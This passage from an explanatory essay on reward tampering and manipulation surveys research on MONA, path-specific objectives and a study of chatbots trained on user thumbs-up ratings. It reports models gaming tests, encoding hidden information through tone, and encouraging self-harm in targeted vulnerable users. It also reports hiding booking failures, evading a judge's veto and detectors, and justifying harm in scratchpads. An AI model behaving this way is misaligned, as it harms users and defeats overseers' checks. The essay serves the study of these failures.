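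Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from it and presumably only hit the blocks by accident. Most of the improvement came from using approval, which judges each action by its expected consequences and lets the agent optimize one step at a time. Decoupling accounts for only the drop from 18% to 6%. The supervisor was unusually well informed, because the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards.

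The argument that the bonus cancels out holds only if tampering affects every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues doubt that this is true in many real situations, because some actions raise only their own rating. Persuasion usually works this way. For example, an assistant that convinced the assessor that drugged patients are thriving would raise the rating for drugging but not the rating for treatment.

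### Planning only as far as the overseer can see

Farquhar returned to the problem with a different group at Google DeepMind. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its next step (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). An overseer adds to that reward an estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The paper uses causal influence diagrams to prove that an ordinarily trained agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over the current ones. An assistant trained with MONA would gain nothing by spending a month persuading a patient to give better ratings next month, but it would still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

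In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Its tests earned reward for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any code would pass, so its measured reward was high but its code was poor. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

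The protection failed when approval depended on outcomes. In another task, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. A frozen copy of the model made a loan decision from each summary, and the researchers based their approval on that decision. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary.

The MONA paper counts this against hindsight feedback, which also depends on predicted outcomes. It favors having overseers judge a step before seeing its results and using other methods to catch single-step deception. But the lie about the television is a single step, and immediate feedback rewarded it. Short-sighted training would protect a patient from slow manipulation, and hindsight feedback from false promises. The two are hard to combine in one system because hindsight feedback makes approval depend on predicted results.

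### Three ways to draw the line for a patient

Designers can apply a path-specific objective to the five actions in at least three ways, depending on what they treat as delicate and what they reward. The default in each case is to do nothing.

The designers could treat the patient's signals and the assessor as delicate and reward the patient's condition. The score then uses the verdict an undisturbed assessor would have reached from undisturbed evidence. The score still depends on whether the infection clears up.

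Designers could instead decide that no machine should have an incentive to manage people's emotions, and treat all affect as delicate, including the patient's. If the reward depends only on affect, every action then gets the default value of -10, minus the penalty for taking it.

Or they could treat only signals and the assessor as delicate and reward felt affect.

| Action | Condition rewarded, signals and assessor delicate | Affect rewarded, all affect delicate | Felt affect rewarded, signals and assessor delicate |
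|---|---|---|---|
| Help | -4 | -13 | -4 |
| Look away | -10 | -10 | -10 |
| Hush the person | -11 | -11 | -11 |
| Drug them | -11 | -11 | 9 |
| Mislead the assessor | -12 | -12 | -12 |

When the reward counts condition, helping scores highest by 6 points, and every shortcut takes effort but earns nothing. When all affect is treated as delicate, relief earns no credit, so the assistant scores highest by looking away and lowest by helping, which takes the most effort. A different default would not change this order, since it would add the same amount to every score. When the reward counts felt affect, the drug scores highest, as it did when the assessor averaged felt affect over the month.

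The mathematics is the same in all three columns, so the result depends on which causal paths the designer excludes. The column in which helping wins also assumes that the assessor judges the condition correctly when nobody interferes. The method can protect a correct judgment from interference, but it can't make an incorrect one correct.

Felt affect might still work as a reward if the designers were more precise about which effects they excluded. They could ignore the drug's direct effect on feelings and count only changes in feeling that come from the infection itself. Drugging would then score -11 and helping -4. But an ordinary painkiller also acts directly on feelings, so relieving a dying patient's pain would earn no reward. To allow painkillers and exclude the bliss drug, the designers would already have to know which kinds of relief are good for people.

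Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find a similar difficulty with preferences. In their example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob never wants to see such material before the change, but always wants to afterwards. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, converting him gives a reward of −100 once and +100 at every later step, so the AI gains by converting him if there are three or more steps.

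Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, and it resembles a path-specific objective whose default keeps preferences fixed. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the AI, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count over time. Each either led to influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that, by its own standard, the best action in many situations was to do nothing. The drugged patient and the neglected one are simple cases of these two failures. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably without having settled the theory.

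### Harm without a motive

Removing an incentive protects people only if the agent's other behavior does little damage. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. The agent may still affect a stable state, but unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad.

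The paper suggests that political views may be fairly stable, because people are already influenced from many directions. The recommender simulation illustrates what happens without that stability, although the drift it shows comes from one of its assumptions about users. The paper also describes a harder case, in which the articles a person finds most interesting are the ones that would radicalize them. A recommender rewarded for showing interesting articles would then radicalize that person even if it gained no reward from the change in their views.

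*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that many preferences are easy to shift by accident. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Choosing something can make people like it more, and people can express different preferences when they rate options than when they choose between them. An assistant that talks to a patient every day can hardly avoid causing such effects.

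Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how preferences change, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and manipulation stays within bounds. They have a point that shaping what people want is sometimes legitimate, as in education and addiction treatment. But their proposal requires somebody to decide which changes are good, a decision path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

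The patient's signals may not be stable either. Suppose the assistant can save a point of effort by treating the infection curtly and impatiently. The patient recovers just as well but learns not to mention symptoms. If condition counts and signals are delicate, curt treatment scores -3 and considerate treatment scores -4. The assistant isn't rewarded for the patient's silence, but there is no penalty for causing it. The patient may then not report the next infection, possibly after the month that the assessor judges.

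Here, a penalty of more than one point for making a patient afraid to speak would put considerate treatment ahead again. Uesato and colleagues likewise recommend combining penalties with methods that remove the incentive to tamper, so that an agent loses reward if its tampering is detected and gains nothing if it isn't.

### Errors in the model of the person

To calculate a path-specific score, the designers need a causal model of the person, because they have to know what the delicate state would have been under the default action. For example, to score treatment of an infection while ignoring its influence on the patient's mood, they need the outcome for a patient whose infection responds to the treatment but whose mood develops as if the infection had gone untreated. Researchers can't observe such a patient in a trial, where each person either receives the treatment or doesn't.

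Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that, beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot determine path-specific effects. Designers have to add assumptions or use a simulator in which they can set each part separately. They also have to decide which variables exist and which affect which, and at least partly observe states such as beliefs and moods.

Carroll's recommender study gives some idea of how accurate a learned model might be. For a long-term recommender trained without a penalty, the model estimated the value of its choices by users' natural preferences at 1.48. The true value was -1.83, so a harmful recommender appeared mildly beneficial. The model's estimates still ranked the penalized recommender higher, and training with the penalty inside the model worked almost as well as training on the simulated users themselves. But the recommender could choose among only six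 mixes of content, which left it few chances to find the model's mistakes.

If the model underestimates how much a certain tone of voice affects patients, some of the gain from using that tone remains in the reward. Small errors like this are tolerable when helping outscores misleading by a wide margin. When the patient's condition is rewarded and the signals and the assessor are treated as delicate, misleading the assessor scores 8 points less than helping. The forged record would gain the assistant 10 points if the model missed its influence completely, so the model would have to miss more than 80% of that influence before forgery scored higher than helping.

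A missing arrow is worse. Suppose the diagram includes the medical record and the patient's face, but not the patient's wife, who phones the assessor every week. The assistant could assure her that the infection is gone, which would subtract 2 from its score, and she would honestly pass this on. The calculation would treat her report as normal evidence, so the verdict would rise to 0 and the assistant would score -2, again higher than its score for helping. The designers would have left the gain intact in the one channel they forgot to draw. When the assistant is a language model, every sentence it writes to someone who might talk to the assessor is a possible channel of this kind.

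## A test of safeguards: language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers have good commercial reasons to train on user feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. These ratings cost nothing to collect, fit the goal of getting people to use the product more, and help tailor answers to each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on such ratings and then tried to stop the harm that followed.

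### Simulated users in four settings

Trying this on real people in distress would be expensive and possibly unethical, so other language models played the users. In the therapy setting, the user is struggling with something like gambling, drinking, anger or theft, and is tempted to give in. The chatbot sees the user's message and notes on their history and character. In the first experiments, every user rated encouragement highly. The other three settings worked similarly.

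| Setting | Situation | What raised the ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something self-destructive or harmful | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of their sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
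| Advice | The user is unsure about something risky, such as skipping medication | Having done it, because the simulation made it a pleasant experience | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user asks for an opinion in words that reveal their own | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations. The chatbot was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. A second model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and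 the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

In terms of the example of the patient with the infection, this rewards the signal the person gives right after the answer and ignores their condition.

Before training, the chatbot behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. KTO only samples replies at random and reinforces the ones that rate well, without searching for manipulative strategies. Chance differences between replies were enough to produce the harmful behavior, as they were for the assistant whose camera happened to face the wall.

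In one therapy conversation, a chef who had promised his wife he would stay clean after an overdose asked about taking heroin just once, to get through a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called it a great idea. In an advice conversation, it suggested that a transplant patient could safely skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. Like the bliss drug in the running example, these answers make people feel better in the moment but leave them worse off later.

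### When only a few users reward harm

Most people who bring an addiction to a therapist probably don't want encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win good ratings from them by harmful means. They repeated the therapy experiment with smaller and smaller shares of gameable users, down to 2%. The other users gave high ratings when the chatbot advised them against the harmful behavior.

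The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, giving suitable advice to most users and harmful advice to the gameable ones. One example has two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who sends the same message about shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When they described him as easily led, it told him to shout more and said his wife should be more submissive.

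A little arithmetic shows why a majority of sensible users does not protect the rest. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 3, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If p is the chance that a user is gameable, encouragement has the higher expected rating when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 3p + 8(1 − p)

which means when p is above one half. A chatbot that knew only that 2% of users are gameable would give everyone good advice. But if a line in the notes raises that chance above one half for a particular person, encouragement rates better with that person, whatever everyone else prefers.

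*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team's online summary, reports that the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how often the chatbot harmed them. It suggests that the number of examples from these users matters more than their share. If 2% of a service's million rated conversations came from such users, the chatbot would have 20,000 examples, which may be plenty to learn from.

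The chatbot can learn whom to target from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible people. This may be because describing someone as gullible made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

The chatbot targeted users less accurately when their opening messages were identical and it could learn about them only from their next reply. It spared some vulnerable users, but about 75% of its conversations with gameable users were still harmful, as were 20% of those with users who had never rewarded bad advice.

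Targeted harm also barely changes averages. If the assistant in the running example treated 98% of its patients and drugged the other 2%, the average condition of all its patients would be -1.18 instead of -1.

### Mixing in safety data

The first safeguard was to mix examples of harmless behavior into every round of training, using two public collections of human judgments, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did not solve the problem, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

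It did improve the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Two of the tests measure sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. One checks how far a model's accuracy shifts when the user suggests an answer, and the other how far its praise shifts when the user says they like or wrote a piece of work. The third measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Williams and colleagues report these scores, where higher is worse:

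| Chatbot | Answers shift | Praise shifts | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model, because nothing in the tests resembled the notes on a gameable user. The one trained with safety data scored best, although it still encouraged self-destructive behavior in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests would have picked it as the safest of the four.

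### A second model with a veto

The other safeguard was a judge. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model than the chatbot, read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before they could serve as good examples. The researchers tried four versions:

- a plain question about whether the chatbot's replies were harmful
- the same task with a long list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2
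- the plain question, but with vetoed conversations added to the bad examples instead of discarded

Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't help. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot agreed that it can be and suggested watching a short film or a trailer before buying a pass, but never mentioned that the booking system was down.

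A user who gets a false confirmation finds out on arriving at the cinema, but one who is talked out of going may never learn that anything went wrong. The safeguard therefore replaced an obvious deception with one that is harder to discover. The judge failed to catch it, even though it had access to the error message and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

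The veto failed for a different reason in the therapy and politics settings. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations, and the ones left were mild, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful. The team tentatively suggests that the chatbot extrapolated. Suppose replies range from 0 (firm advice against relapse) to 10 (enthusiastic support), and the judge discards everything above 4. Among the remaining replies, a 4 still gets a better rating than a 3, and a 3 a better rating than a 2. A model that learns "more support is better" from these examples may then produce an 8, though it was never rewarded for one.

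If this is right, even a judge that assesses every conversation correctly would not be enough, because training on the harmless ones can still push the model toward harmful behavior. Developers would also have to make sure that slightly worse replies don't consistently get better ratings, which is much harder to check.

### Why penalties favor what a detector misses

The booking result is an example of a general problem with penalties. Suppose the assistant in the running example earns the patient's signal minus its cost, and loses P points whenever a detector flags its behavior as manipulation. Its average score for an action is

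(signal − cost) − P · (chance of being flagged)

The table can include one more shortcut, in which the assistant tells the patient, kindly but falsely, that the pain is a sign of healing. The patient stops complaining, so the signal is 0, and the persuasion costs 2. The detector flags this only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags honest treatment, because good nurses also reassure patients.

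| Action | Signal minus cost | Chance of being flagged | Score, P = 20 | Score, P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | -4 | 5% | -5 | -9 |
| Look away | -10 | 0% | -10 | -10 |
| Hush the person | -1 | 90% | -19 | -91 |
| Drug them | 9 | 95% | -10 | -86 |
| Falsely reassure them | -2 | 5% | -3 | -7 |

Without the penalty, the assistant would drug the patient, and false reassurance would rank third. The penalty lowers the scores for drugging and scolding enough that false reassurance ranks first. Raising P from 20 to 100 leaves false reassurance 2 points ahead of helping, because the detector cannot distinguish between them. When P exceeds 160, looking away scores highest, because an assistant that does nothing never triggers the detector.

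For helping to beat a shortcut, the extra penalty on the shortcut has to exceed what it gains:

P · (chance of flagging the shortcut − chance of flagging help) > (shortcut's gain over helping)

A better detector therefore helps. If it flagged false reassurance 20% of the time, any P between about 14.5 and 120 would make helping the best of the five actions. But a capable optimizer can look for other kinds of influence, and it only needs to find one that the detector rarely flags.

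A detector's accuracy before training is therefore also a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. If it catches 95 of 100 kinds of manipulation and always misses the other five, it catches 95% of a random sample. Training a model against it leaves mostly the five kinds it misses, so it then catches almost none of the manipulation that remains. This happened with the block-pushing agent described earlier. Training against a detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on how much the detector catches and whether developers keep updating it, according to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) and *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026).

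Path-specific objectives do not require a detector, but they would not fix the therapy setting by themselves. This is because the gameable users in that setting already want encouragement when they arrive, just as Bob might already be a conspiracy theorist.

### Harmful advice with caring reasons

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write its reasoning in a scratchpad the user could not see before answering. They instructed it to keep questioning its own motives, but it still almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

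In the most extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a man would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. He had never used it and was wary of drugs. Only one of the chatbot's 20 answers advised him against it. In another, the chatbot misread the notes and reasoned that he would die unless he took the drug.

The training had rewarded only the final answers, not this written reasoning. The researchers call the result "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). It resembles the self-deception that could undermine a reward based on the assistant's beliefs. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reaches its answer. The instructions were also unusually forceful. Still, a developer who checked the scratchpad for signs of compassion would have found many of them alongside potentially lethal advice.

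### What the simulation leaves open

The harm is partly built into the experiment. In the overspending conversations, the model playing a gameable user was instructed that this user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. A chatbot that learned from those ratings was almost certain to affirm such decisions. It was harder to predict how quickly a safety-trained model would change, how few users it would take, and how little the safeguards would achieve. The researchers also acknowledge that some details are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and risky choices in the advice setting always turn out pleasantly.

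The study used GPT-4o-mini to score conversations for harm, with different instructions for each kind of harm. It did not measure anyone's welfare, and even perfectly accurate scores would not show how people fared over the following month. GPT-4o-mini also acted as the vetoing judge, so any harm it tends to miss could have escaped both the safeguard and the measurement.

The models were also small. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three Gemma 2 models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, and today's leading systems are far more capable. A stronger model might recognize the harm and resist, or it might find better ways to win ratings. The researchers expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective. They could not test manipulation that develops slowly, because training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm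 than training on one or two turns.

They do mention some evidence from outside the simulation. The best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. That is suggestive, but there are only a few cases, and the platforms may have differed from others in many ways, including who used them.

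### Ratings and wellbeing in real users

Users' immediate ratings can agree with later benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup with a control app that had only a survey. Right after the session, 94 chatbot users rated how likely they were to recommend it at 7.92 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.80 for 109 controls. About 62% of the chatbot users and 19% of the controls reported a sudden insight. A week later, the figures were 56% and 23% among those who responded, and the study reports a lasting reduction in distress.

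So the group that liked its session more also felt better later. This doesn't show that the individuals who gave the highest ratings improved the most. The researchers had designed the session to change beliefs, whereas a chatbot trained on thousands of ratings might have drifted toward agreeing that the former partner was to blame. Less distress is also an incomplete measure of success, although it is much of what people want in a breakup.

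The evidence on longer use is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who used chatbots for company and measured how intensely they used them, how far they treated them as companions, and how much they confided in them. People who scored higher at the start tended to score higher later, and through this continued use they had slightly lower wellbeing. The estimated indirect effects were -0.02 to -0.03, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.048. The study found no direct link between early use and later wellbeing after accounting for these factors.

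The study measured later use and later wellbeing at the same follow-up, so people may have used the chatbot more because they had already started to feel worse. It also measured engagement rather than ratings. But companies can train on engagement too, and even a small negative effect would matter if a product's reward grew with every extra hour of use.

A randomized trial can separate these explanations better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) assigned people to an app called Flourish or to a control group and compared their wellbeing at weeks 2, 4 and 6. Participants had to use the app twice a week but averaged 3.5 days, which the researchers take as a sign of its appeal. A trial like this can show whether an appealing app is also good for people. To find out what training on ratings does, researchers would have to compare a chatbot trained on immediate ratings with one trained on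 later wellbeing. The shopping study of hindsight feedback made a similar comparison, but only with pretend purchases.
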